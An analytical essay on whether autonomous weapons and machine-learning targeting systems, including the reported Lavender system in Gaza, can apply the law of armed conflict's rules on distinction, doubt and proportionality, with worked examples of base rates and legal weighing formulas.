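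Bruun and colleagues describe a 2022 workshop in Stockholm where legal experts wanted limits on this kind of reliance on machines, partly because some rules require judgements about context that engineers can't translate into technical indicators. States and experts also disagree about whether a profile is precise enough to describe a target. The Protocol prohibits attacks that are not directed at a "specific military objective". Some lawyers think a class of targets, such as enemy tanks, can meet this description, while others think an autonomous weapon must have one particular target.

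### Open texture and hard cases

The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart explained in 1958 why the last step is hard to capture in a definition. He imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but its wording doesn't settle whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the unclear ones its penumbra. In the unclear cases, an official has to choose whether to apply the rule, usually by considering its purpose. Hart later called this feature of legal language open texture, a term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

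Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied that purpose can matter even in the core. Suppose veterans want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the rule was probably not meant for it. A targeting classifier could face almost the same case. If it gives a tank outside a museum a score of 0.99 for "tank", it is right, but a weapon that attacks the tank may be destroying a civilian object. The score measures the classifier's confidence about appearance, and a high score doesn't make the legal question easy.

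Anne Gardner, a researcher at Stanford, tried to make a program recognise hard legal questions. Her 1987 book describes how the program analysed an exam question in which a buyer and a seller negotiate by telegram over a carload of salt. The program had legal rules about offers and acceptances, common-sense rules about the ordinary meaning of words, and examples from decided cases. To find out whether a telegram was an acceptance, it looked for an answer in the common-sense rules and then for examples that contradicted it. Broadly, a question was easy if the program found an answer and no contrary example, and hard otherwise. The program resolved the easy questions itself and set out the possible analyses of the hard ones for a lawyer.

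A weapon could use Gardner's method to attack only in easy cases and refer the rest to a person. But the method treats a question as easy when the program contains no contrary example, which is another version of the closed-world problem. A program with no example of a memorial tank would treat every tank as an easy case. Courts have decided so few cases about attacks that the program's developers would have to think of most of the contrary examples themselves.

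### What a classifier can learn, and from whom

A classifier can only be as good as the labels on its training examples. Good labels are much harder to obtain for some of the predicates that distinction requires than for others.

| Predicate | What sensors can record | What else decides it | Who could label examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a certain type of fighter aircraft | Shape, speed, radar return | Very little | Image analysts, using known aircraft |
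| Is a house in military use | People and vehicles arriving, radio signals | Who they are and whether they are still there | Intelligence analysts, often without confirmation |
| Is a bridge that contributes to the fighting | Position, traffic | Both sides' plans | Military planners, for one operation at a time |
| Is taking a direct part in hostilities | Weapons, firing, digging beside a road | The act's consequences and its link to the conflict | Military lawyers, who may disagree |
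| Is surrendering | Raised hands, white flag, discarded weapon | Whether hostile acts continue | Actors in staged scenes, or soldiers after a capture |
| Is incapacitated by wounds | Posture, movement, body heat | Whether the person can still fight | Medics, after an examination |

A fighter aircraft's appearance nearly always settles the first part of the test in Article 52(2), an effective contribution to military action. It usually makes the second part, a definite military advantage, easy to settle too. A bridge's status can change within days. Suppose that on Monday an enemy brigade is about to retreat across a bridge, so destroying it would trap the brigade. By Thursday the brigade has surrendered, and the attacker's own army needs the bridge. The bridge is a military objective on Monday but not on Thursday. Photographs from the two days may be identical, so more of them would not help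 a classifier tell the two cases apart.

Engineers could also give a model the relevant plans and intelligence, and train it on planners' past decisions about bridges. The labels would then be one army's forecasts, and perhaps nobody ever checked them. Lawyers in another army might label the same object differently. The United States considers that an object can qualify as a military objective by contributing to an enemy's ability to sustain a war, and from 2015 it bombed tanker trucks that carried oil for the Islamic State group. The ICRC and many lawyers consider income from oil too remote from military action. Someone must therefore choose between these positions before anyone can correctly label a picture of a tanker truck.

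### Direct participation in hostilities

The treaties don't define direct participation in hostilities. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance that requires an act to meet three criteria:

- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
- Direct causation: the act, or a coordinated operation that it is an integral part of, causes the harm in one causal step.
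- Belligerent nexus: the act is specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another.

By these criteria, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is taking a direct part in hostilities, but one who drives it from a factory to a port is not, even though the truck, driver and crates may look the same. A bank robber who shoots at soldiers while escaping may meet the first two criteria but not the third, because the robber isn't shooting to support a party to the conflict.

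The main dispute concerns members of organised armed groups. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) explains that the ICRC considers someone who takes on a "continuous combat function" in such a group to be effectively a combatant, who loses civilian status and may be targeted even between battles. The group's cooks, recruiters and fundraisers remain civilians unless they join in the fighting. Critics object that this gives insurgents better protection than soldiers, since an army's cook is a lawful target at any time. The ICRC uses a narrow test because armed groups rarely have uniforms or enlistment papers, and a broad test of membership could make a target of anyone who has given a fighter a meal. The US manual uses no fixed set of criteria and considers all the circumstances, including how important the act is to the enemy's operations.

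Flagging an armed group's cook is a correct detection for a classifier trained to recognise members of the group, but a false alarm for one trained on the ICRC's test. A published accuracy figure therefore means little unless the army also explains which category its analysts were labelling.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they can't distinguish civilians from fighters. It argues that many forms of participation in hostilities are visible, since a machine can recognise whether a person is armed and whether the weapon points at soldiers. It concedes that acting as a lookout, directing mortar fire by phone, carrying supplies and laying bombs can be hard to detect. A conservative program would treat people doing these things as civilians until it had conclusive evidence that they were participating. This would avoid most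 unlawful attacks on civilians, but where fighters dress like everyone else, the weapon would fail to identify many of them until they opened fire.

### Surrender and wounds

Surrender is easier to recognise than an unexpressed intention, because Article 41 protects people who "clearly" express an intention to surrender and who abstain from hostile acts and attempts to escape. Soldiers can express it by putting down their weapons and raising their hands, showing a white flag, or calling out. *Bombs, Bots* points out that machines can recognise visible signals of this kind, and reports that some autonomous platforms already do.

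In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on the island of Faylaka signalled their surrender to an American reconnaissance drone, whose operators saw them on a screen. An autonomous weapon would need to recognise the signal itself, in smoke or darkness and perhaps within a second or two, and it might not hear a shout over its own rotors. Real surrenders are also rare in training data, and actors in a staged scene may raise their hands much more neatly than a frightened soldier with an injured arm. But if raising their hands always stopped the weapon from attacking, enemy soldiers would be tempted to fake surrender, although the law forbids it.

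Wounds that put someone out of the fight are harder to recognise, because a soldier who is bleeding heavily and still shooting remains a lawful target. *Bombs, Bots* compares an infantryman clearing a trench, who can see and hear the wounded, with a pilot flying over at high speed. The pilot has a weaker duty to recognise them because the information isn't available. By the same reasoning, a weapon with poor sensors could be lawful in some places even though it can't recognise a wound.

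That reasoning is right about the pilot, but on its own it would give armies a reason to buy worse sensors. The duty to take feasible precautions partly limits this, because an army that could have sent a better-equipped drone at little cost has to explain why it didn't. Training data for wounds is also becoming easier to collect. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has held competitions in which drones and ground robots assess simulated casualties from a distance. The organisers know which injuries they simulated, so they can label every case, but they can't easily simulate an enemy who is hiding a wound or pretending to have one.

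### Recognition in unfamiliar conditions

Published accuracy figures for military classifiers are scarce, and the best-known ones predate today's strongest vision models. In 2024 Bloomberg reported results from exercises with Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition project. Human analysts correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30% in snow.

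Lower accuracy is more dangerous when the classifier's confidence does not fall with it, as may happen. In 2021 the American general Daniel Simpson described an experimental program that had learned to find a single missile seen at an angle. When it received images of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence implied 90% accuracy. A written rule that permitted attacks above 0.9 confidence would have permitted attacks based on these wrong answers.

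People also change their appearance on purpose. Paul Scharre recounts in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) how eight marines tested a detector that engineers had trained on pictures of marines walking. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. It detected none of the eight. A current model would probably detect a person under a box, but an enemy would then look for another disguise. A classifier's average accuracy on last year's images therefore doesn't show how it will perform against an opponent trying to fool it.

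When the targets are equipment, people can manage much of this risk by limiting where the weapon operates. *Bombs, Bots* gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that may attack heavy construction vehicles by mistake. The error is predictable, so a commander can keep the weapon away from building sites. Limits like this are much less useful when fighters and civilians dress alike and live in the same streets.

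### Why an accurate classifier can flag mostly civilians

Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fighters and 980 are civilians. It flags 95% of the fighters (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the civilians unflagged (its specificity). It therefore flags 19 fighters and 49 civilians, so only 28% of the 68 people it flags are fighters.

The general formula is:

share of flagged people who are fighters = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

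The base rate is the share of fighters among everyone the classifier examines, here 2%. In a trench system where 900 of 1,000 people are fighters, the same classifier would flag 855 fighters and 5 civilians, so 99.4% of those flagged would be fighters. An army could therefore test a classifier on a front line, get excellent results, and then use it in a town where most of the people it flags are civilians.

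With a specificity of 99%, the classifier would flag about 10 civilians in the town, and 66% of the people flagged would be fighters. For that share to reach 95%, it could flag only one of the 980 civilians, a specificity of 99.9%. Alternatively, a second classifier with the same accuracy as the original could check the 68 people originally flagged. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, about 18 fighters and 2 or 3 civilians would remain flagged, so 88% would be fighters. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because both classifiers may misclassify a farmer carrying a long-handled tool as a fighter.

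Real systems have had much lower base rates. In 2015 The Intercept published slides about SKYNET, a program in which the US National Security Agency looked for al-Qaeda couriers in the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan. One version had a false alarm rate of 0.18% when set to miss half the couriers. That rate would produce about 99,000 false alarms among 55 million people. The highest score belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera bureau chief whose work included interviewing militants. The slides don't show that anyone used the scores to choose targets for strikes.

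### How much doubt bars an attack

If the only information about a person is a flag that is right 28% of the time, nearly any reading of the rule on doubt in Article 50(1) bars an attack. As that percentage rises, the readings begin to differ on whether an attack is allowed.

Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, read Articles 50(1) and 52(3) narrowly in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The diplomats who drafted Article 50(1) replaced "presumed" with "considered", partly to make the rule easier for soldiers to understand. Nasu and Watts conclude that the rule was meant to stop armies from attacking people before checking who they are, and that it applies only when there is a real reason for doubt. Article 52(3) uses "presumed", but covers only objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, and only doubt about their current use. It doesn't cover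 doubt about whether an object's location or intended future use makes it a military objective.

Some states weigh the doubt against the stakes. Nasu and Watts cite Norway's manual, which compares the degree of doubt with the importance of the attack and the consequences of not attacking. The ICRC's guidance on direct participation also refers to the certainty that is reasonably achievable, the urgency of the situation and the harm a mistake would cause, as Kobi Leins and Helen Durham note in another post in Articles of War's series on the manual revision. A programmer could express this approach as a threshold. If W is the cost of wrongly attacking a civilian and M is the cost of failing to attack a fighter, attacking has the lower expected cost only when the probability p that the person is a fighter satisfies:

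p > W ÷ (W + M)

If wrongly killing a civilian is nine times as bad as missing a fighter, the formula permits an attack only when p, the probability that the person is a fighter, exceeds 0.9. If the two errors are equally bad, p need only exceed 0.5. At p = 0.28, the formula would permit an attack only if missing a fighter were about 2.6 times as bad as killing a civilian. No treaty sets these values, and many lawyers would reject the formula because it permits attacking someone who is probably a civilian if the suspected target is valuable enough.

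In *Redefining Doubt*, published in Articles of War, Van Coller surveys national manuals and finds that most follow the treaty's wording with small changes. Australia gives people the "benefit of the doubt", while the Netherlands protects them until there is proof to the contrary. Nigeria's manual suggests resolving doubt about an object by stopping and searching it, which soldiers at a checkpoint can do but a loitering munition can't.

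The 2015 American manual warned that a presumption of civilian status would encourage enemies to hide among civilians. The 2023 revision adopted the presumption, with a footnote saying that it does not introduce complex rules of evidence like those of a court. The US Department of Defense also affirmed that commanders may act quickly on good-faith assessments.

Nasu and Watts object that the new presumption goes further than the Protocol, because it applies to every object and doesn't depend on doubt. Brian Cox and Geoffrey Corn, as Van Coller reports, criticize the manual for not specifying how much information overcomes the presumption. Michael Schmitt, who supports the revision, thinks an attacker must positively conclude that the target is a military objective but may do so despite some uncertainty. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes*, finds that the revision leaves confusion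 about how to implement it. The institutions that would implement it have since weakened. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Secretary Hegseth removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams that worked to limit civilian harm.

Whoever decides which scores lead to an attack also has to consider the base rate, meaning the share of fighters among the people being classified, because it is part of the available information. A commander who assumes that 95% of the people flagged by a classifier with 95% sensitivity and specificity are fighters has misunderstood the evidence.

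### When designers expect mistakes

*Bombs, Bots* also asks whether it is unlawful to use a weapon known to mistake some civilians for fighters. In its example, an enemy headquarters contains mostly soldiers and five to ten civilians. A bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed drone would kill the soldiers, whose uniforms it recognises, and perhaps three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The article argues that using the drone doesn't violate distinction, because the commander is attacking the headquarters with either weapon and a bomb can't distinguish between people at all.

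The argument is persuasive about this building, since it would be odd if the law required the commander to choose the weapon that kills more civilians. But it depends on the building being a military objective in its own right, so that the attacker can count the civilians as incidental harm. If the drone is searching a street for individual fighters, people are the only targets, and it has singled out each civilian it shoots. Sari's view that the duty to verify attaches to the actual person would then fully apply, as it does for the 49 civilians in the base-rate example.

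### What is known about Lavender

Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza, is the most widely discussed machine-learning system for identifying people as targets. Much of the public account comes from anonymous sources, and the military disputes important parts of it.

Abraham (2024) reported in *'Lavender'*, published in +972 Magazine, that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The six intelligence officers interviewed said the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's results were errors. One said that checking a target often took about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the person was male. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the military replied that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people it could attack.

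The military's own material supports part of the reporting. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes a 2023 presentation in which an officer who led AI work at the signals intelligence unit 8200 explained a tool for "finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or shared its technology. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak say Lavender gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Officers can choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target.

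The tool in the presentation used positive-unlabelled learning. Its training data contain some people whom analysts have identified as militants, and a much larger group whose status nobody has confirmed. The program looks for traits that the identified militants share and searches for them in everyone else. In a standard version of the method, which Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published in 2008, the estimate is:

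probability of being a militant = probability of being on the list of identified militants ÷ c

Here c is the share of all militants who are on the list, and both probabilities are for people with the same traits. Suppose someone's traits give a 10% probability of being on the list. If analysts think they have identified a fifth of all militants, they will calculate a 50% probability that the person is one. If they have actually identified half, the correct probability is 20%. The method also assumes that the identified militants are typical of all militants. If analysts found them mainly through their phone calls, the program may learn to recognise people who make certain calls. It isn't publicly known whether Lavender makes this calculation.

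The labels may also have been too broad. According to Fortune (2024), summarising Abraham's report, the training data included some civil defence workers, who generally have civilian protection. Human Rights Watch adds that a book by the head of Unit 8200 lists repeated changes of phone or address as a possible sign of militancy. That trait would have described many civilians after more than a million people were ordered to leave their homes.

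The reported 10% error rate must refer to the people Lavender flagged, because a tenth of Gaza's population of about 2.2 million would be far more than the 37,000 flagged. If the rate holds for all 37,000, about 3,700 were flagged in error. Abraham reported that the figure came from a manual check of several hundred results for links to Hamas. A Hamas member with no combat function would therefore have counted as a correct result, although the ICRC would consider that person a civilian. Confirming that a target is male would catch few of these errors.

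The documentary *NAZA* revived the dispute in September 2026. Its title is the military's Hebrew acronym for expected civilian deaths. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that the film draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel. Yuval Abraham, who wrote the 2024 report, made it with Rachel Szor, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejected the allegations and said nobody could verify the witnesses' identities. A military official later said that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees had worked only in the first, according to i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026). Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026) reports that the military also denied letting AI select targets. The Guardian, which produced the film, denied that the witnesses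 were junior officers and said its investigation used classified documents and more than 100 sources, according to Maariv.

Critics and defenders also disagree about how the technology affected the war as a whole. The military told The Washington Post, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced incidental harm. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that making each strike more precise allowed the military to carry out far more of them. By the military's count, it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. These totals include buildings and other targets that Lavender did not propose, so they can't be used to measure Lavender's effect.

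RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully assess the reports without access to the military's systems. It would be especially informative to know how many of the people Lavender flagged were rejected at later stages. If human analysts rejected most of them, Lavender served as a source of leads. If they approved nearly everyone, its score threshold largely determined who became a target, even though a person authorised each strike.

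## Proportionality: weighing military advantage against civilian harm

An attacker who has correctly identified a military objective must still judge whether the expected incidental harm would be excessive. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for this. Legal theorists have nevertheless built models of weighing, mostly to explain how constitutional courts do it, and researchers in the Netherlands have written a formula for weapons.

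Suppose an enemy rocket launcher in a yard beside a block of flats has been firing at the attacker's supply depot. The attacker expects a strike on the launcher to kill five civilians. The launcher is undoubtedly a military objective, so the only question is whether five deaths are too many.

### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy drew his model of how judges weigh competing principles from decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Critics such as Jürgen Habermas had objected that weighing has no rational standards, so judges do it arbitrarily or out of habit. In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, Alexy (2003) replies that weighing has a structure. The more an act damages one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. A judge rates the damage and the importance separately as light, moderate or serious, and then compares the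 ratings. For example, the court considered mandatory health warnings a light interference with tobacco producers' freedom to do business and the dangers of smoking a serious reason for it, so the warnings were clearly proportionate.

Business and health have no common unit, but Alexy thinks judges don't need one. Judges compare how much each matters under the constitution, which gives them a shared point of view even when they disagree. The Protocol might provide such a point of view for judging attacks, though no court settles disagreements about it as the German court does for the constitution.

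Alexy puts the comparison into a formula. For the strike on the launcher, it becomes:

weight of civilian protection = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The symbols with a 1 refer to civilian protection and those with a 2 to military advantage. I is the size of the loss to civilians if the strike goes ahead, or to the attacker if it doesn't. It is 1 if the loss is light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. W is the importance of the principle in general, and it cancels out if both principles are equally important. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions. It is 1 if they are certain, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false. Civilian protection prevails if the result is above 1, and military advantage prevails if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, in which balancing doesn't determine the answer.

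Five deaths are a serious loss, so I₁ = 4. If the depot can withstand more rockets for a few days, the loss from holding fire is moderate, so I₂ = 2. With equal general importance and certain facts, the result is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and the attacker must hold fire. But if it is only plausible that the flats are occupied, R₁ falls to ½ and the result is 1, a stalemate. If the attacker has hardly checked whether the flats are occupied, R₁ is ¼, the result is ½, and the strike may go ahead.

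An attacker could therefore justify the strike more easily by knowing less about the people in the flats. This problem arises because Alexy designed the formula for laws that restrict rights. In the German decision on cannabis, the restriction of liberty was certain and the danger of the drug was only plausible, so the uncertainty weakened the state's case. In an air strike, much of the uncertainty is about the harm to the people the rule protects. A programmer would have to keep R₁ at 1 and put the uncertainty into the estimate of the harm.

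The result also depends on Alexy's choice of numbers. The version with plausible facts gave a stalemate. If light, moderate and serious had the values 1, 2 and 3 instead, the result would be (3 × ½) ÷ 2 = 0.75, and the strike could go ahead. With 1, 3 and 9 it would be (9 × ½) ÷ 3 = 1.5, and the attacker would have to hold fire. Both sets keep the grades in the same order as Alexy's numbers do. *On Apples and Oranges* discusses whether Alexy's grades measure cases or only rank them. Dividing one grade by another is justified only if they measure. Riehm criticises the way Alexy forms the scale as not transparent.

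Alexy uses numbers to illustrate an argument whose real premises are judgements, not to measure anything, and he thinks that legal scales can only be crude. Three grades are too crude for targeting, since five deaths and fifty would both count as serious. Alexy also describes a scale of nine grades, from 1 for a very light loss to 256 for a very serious one, but he considers 27 grades incomprehensible because nobody could say what "seriously slightly moderate" meant.

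Alexy's model also differs from the rule on attack in that civilian protection prevails as soon as the result exceeds 1, while the Protocol prohibits only excessive harm. A lawyer could argue that at a result of 2 the harm outweighs the advantage but is not excessive, in which case the formula would need a higher threshold.

### Weighing without numbers

In *The Logic of Proportionality*, the Italian legal theorist Giovanni Sartor argues that people judge effects on values by rough arithmetic, without using numbers. They judge length this way when they see that one line is about twice as long as another without measuring either, and experiments suggest that rats and pigeons also add and divide rough quantities. As an example involving values, few would deny that a much longer period of detention without a judge's approval greatly reduces liberty. Załuski, in *Remarks on Giovanni Sartor's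 Paper*, calls this reasoning quantitative but non-numerical.

Sartor compares every action with doing nothing, which he writes as ∅. The impact of an action α on a value v is:

impact of α on v = utility of v after α − utility of v after ∅

"Utility" here means any kind of good, not only happiness. The merit of an action is the sum of its gains on all relevant values minus the sum of its losses. To decide whether to strike the launcher, the commander first imagines the next few days without a strike, in which the depot loses some of its ammunition and the residents live. With the strike, the ammunition is safe and five residents die. The commander might judge the loss somewhat greater than the gain and hold fire, without putting a figure on either.

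Rough judgements of this kind still have to be consistent. A commander who accepts the strike with five expected deaths must also accept it with three, if nothing else changes. Counting a loss twice is also a mistake. Sartor gives the example of a company that would lose 100 by dropping an old product and gain 150 from a new one. The net gain of 50 already includes the loss, so the company would be wrong to reject the change because 50 is less than 100. Military planners would make the same mistake if they lowered a target's advantage score because civilians lived beside it, and then weighed the lowered score against the harm to those civilians.

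Sartor usually assumes diminishing returns, so that each further improvement in a value adds less than the one before. This assumption is doubtful for military advantage. Destroying the last of ten launchers may matter more than destroying the first, because the shelling stops only when none are left.

Sartor also distinguishes action-norms, which require or forbid an act under given conditions, from value-norms, which require people to give a value its due weight. The ban on attacking civilians is an action-norm, so no military advantage can justify a breach. Proportionality works like a value-norm. Sartor suggests that courts could review decisions under value-norms only for unreasonable mistakes, judged by what people knew at the time. This test is close to the reasonable commander standard.

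A weapon can't use a magnitude that exists only in a commander's mind, so this model is better suited to checking people's decisions than to making them. A program could record a commander's comparisons and flag an approval that contradicts an earlier refusal.

### Ranking values

Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation, which he set out in 2003, needs no quantities at all. It adds values to Dung's frameworks of arguments that attack each other. Each argument promotes a value, and an audience is a group of people, or a single person, with a particular ranking of values. The rule for defeat is:

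A defeats B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not rank B's value above A's.

One argument about the launcher is "destroy it, because it is shelling our depot", which promotes military advantage. Another is "hold fire, because five civilians would die", which promotes civilian protection. The two arguments attack each other, and an audience accepts only the one that promotes the value it ranks higher.

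If someone then reports that all the residents left yesterday, the report becomes a third argument, which attacks the claim that five civilians would die. In Bench-Capon's model, every audience ranks facts above values, so both audiences now accept the strike. The model therefore separates disagreements that better information could settle from those it could not.

A fixed ranking of values is a poor way to assess proportionality because it takes no account of amounts. An audience that ranks military advantage first would accept a strike even if it caused five hundred deaths, while one that ranks civilian protection first would reject it even if it caused one. In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) contrast this approach with their own, which compares how far a given attack would satisfy each value instead of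 ranking them.

### A formula for targeting, and a reversed inequality

The same three researchers had published a simpler version of the test. In this version, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers (2022), in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, call an attack lawful if:

incidental harm ÷ military advantage ≤ p

The number p is the ratio of harm to advantage at which harm becomes excessive. Suppose the strike on the launcher has a harm of 5 and an advantage of 10, and p is 0.4. The ratio is 0.5, so the strike is unlawful. If the depot holds the ammunition for tomorrow's offensive, the advantage might be 20. With the same harm, the ratio is then 0.25, and the strike is lawful. A greater advantage can justify more harm, as the treaty rule requires.

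The 2023 article replaces harm with the well-being of civilians, which is inversely proportional to it. In the simplest case, well-being is 1 divided by harm, so a harm of 5 gives a well-being of 0.2. As printed, an attack passes the proportionality test if:

expected military advantage ≤ p × expected civilian well-being

With p = 50, the right-hand side is 50 × 0.2 = 10. An attack with an advantage of 10 passes and one with an advantage of 20 fails, although both do the same harm. An attack with no advantage always passes, however many people it kills. This reverses the law and contradicts the article's description of the rule, under which attacks are illegal if their harm is excessive in relation to their advantage, so the inequality is probably a slip.

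The correct form follows from the 2022 test. Replacing harm with 1 ÷ well-being gives 1 ÷ (advantage × well-being) ≤ p, and rearranging this gives:

military advantage × civilian well-being ≥ 1 ÷ p

In this form, p again means the harm allowed for each unit of advantage, so a value of 50 would be extremely permissive and both attacks would pass. With a value of 0.4, one attack would pass and the other would fail, because each unit of harm would require at least 2.5 units of advantage (1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5).

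| Harm | Well-being | Advantage | As printed, p = 50 | Corrected, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 ≤ 10, passes | 2 < 2.5, fails |
| 5 | 0.2 | 20 | 20 > 10, fails | 4 ≥ 2.5, passes |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 ≤ 10, passes | 0 < 2.5, fails |
| 50 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 ≤ 1, passes | 0.02 < 2.5, fails |

The article's formula for minimising harm also multiplies advantage by well-being, which supports this correction.

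Another problem arises because the article works with expected values, meaning averages weighted by probability. Suppose the strike is equally likely to cause a harm of 1 or of 9. The expected harm is 5, but the expected well-being is the average of 1 and 1/9, about 0.56, which corresponds to a harm of only 1.8. With an advantage of 10 and p = 0.4, the corrected test gives 5.6 and the strike passes, while the 2022 test applied to the expected harm gives 0.5 and the strike fails. This definition of well-being makes a risky strike look safer for civilians than it is, and it is undefined when the harm is zero. The simplest remedy is to drop well-being and require that expected harm be at most p times expected advantage.

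The related conference paper *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (Zurek, Mohajeriparizi and colleagues, 2022) presents a formal model and an experimental verification, which the 2023 article cites in support of some of its tests. The experiment can support the printed inequality only if it ran that inequality. A programmer without legal expertise can also catch this kind of error by generating thousands of pairs of attacks that differ only in advantage and checking that the verdict never changes from lawful to unlawful as the advantage rises. The result model of precedent uses the same *a fortiori* reasoning.

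### Where p and the scales could come from

The number p means nothing without the scales. If a programmer doubles every advantage score and halves p, all the verdicts stay the same. Someone therefore has to define a unit of advantage before anyone can discuss the right value of p.

Zurek and his co-authors build military advantage from more specific values, such as ground gained and disruption of the enemy's activity. To score these values, they suggest either writing a formula that uses the weapon's characteristics and the numbers of soldiers, civilians and buildings, or training a model on scores that people assign to many possible outcomes. They consider this scoring the main technical and moral difficulty, and the comparison afterwards easy. Any commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but it is much less clear whether a health worker's death is graver than a farmer's, or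 whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with guests inside.

Court decisions could in principle narrow the range for p, but judges don't score military advantage. If they did, a ruling that an attack with a harm of 5 and an advantage of 10 was lawful would mean that p is at least 0.5, and a ruling that an attack with a harm of 40 and an advantage of 20 was unlawful would mean that p is below 2. To use the Galić judgment, an analyst would have to invent a number for the advantage of shelling soldiers at a football match, and the limit on p would depend on that number.

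A single p also makes the permitted harm rise in direct proportion to the advantage. If five deaths are acceptable for a launcher worth 20 units, then five hundred are acceptable for a headquarters worth 2,000. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol says that incidental losses should never be extensive, but many military lawyers reject this because the treaty requires harm to be compared with advantage and sets no ceiling. A programmer could add a ceiling in one line of code, but that would adopt the commentary's position in the dispute.

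### Estimating the harm

Predicting how many civilians an attack will kill is different from judging whether that number is excessive. The prediction concerns facts, so investigators can in principle compare it with what happened. Armed forces make such predictions through a procedure called collateral damage estimation.

In outline, American analysts begin by checking whether any civilian buildings lie within the area that the weapon could affect. If some do, the analysts look for a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse or a different angle of attack that would keep the blast away from them. When this isn't enough, they estimate the casualties roughly as follows:

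expected casualties = affected floor area × people per unit of area × share of those people who become casualties

For the block of flats, the blast might affect 1,000 square metres. If there is one person for every 50 square metres at night, 20 people are at risk, and if a quarter of them die, the estimate is five deaths. The density usually comes from a table organised by building type and time of day. The table can't account for a family that has taken in twelve relatives, or for residents sheltering together on the ground floor.

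Learned models could improve these estimates, for example by counting people in drone footage or predicting how a wall will collapse. According to HCSS (2025), armed forces already often use AI systems to help estimate collateral damage. But such models need accurate records of past strikes, and an army that never visits the site may not know how many people its bombs killed. The information that counts as reasonably available also varies a great deal, because attackers can assess harm carefully when they plan a strike in advance, but not when they have to choose targets during combat (Gillard, 2018).

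Reports from Gaza show how a method of estimation can weaken the proportionality test. Just Security describes a rough statistical estimate of how many people were in a house. The Israeli military typically did not watch the house to check this estimate, which could be well out of date by the time of the strike. According to Abraham's 2024 article on Lavender, if the army believed that half of a neighbourhood's residents had left, the software counted a house that normally had ten residents as having five.

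Families tend to leave together. If half the families in the neighbourhood have gone, half the houses may be empty while the other half still have ten people in them. An estimate of five people per house is then right on average but wrong for nearly every house. With a limit of five civilian deaths per strike, an officer could approve strikes on all the houses, although half the strikes would kill up to twice the permitted number. Watching a house for an hour might have shown whether it was empty.

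Averages can also conceal rare disasters. Zurek and his co-authors let a designer leave out results below a chosen probability. Suppose a strike has a 96% chance of killing two people and a 4% chance of setting off a fuel store and killing 200. The expected number of deaths is 9.9, but with a 5% cutoff it falls to 1.9. The Protocol refers to harm that an attacker may "expect" but doesn't state how unlikely a result has to be before the attacker may disregard it.

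### Casualty cut-offs

Some armies turn these estimates into orders by setting a number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer must not approve a strike or must ask someone more senior. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that planners had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military let mid-level commanders order attacks that could put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025).

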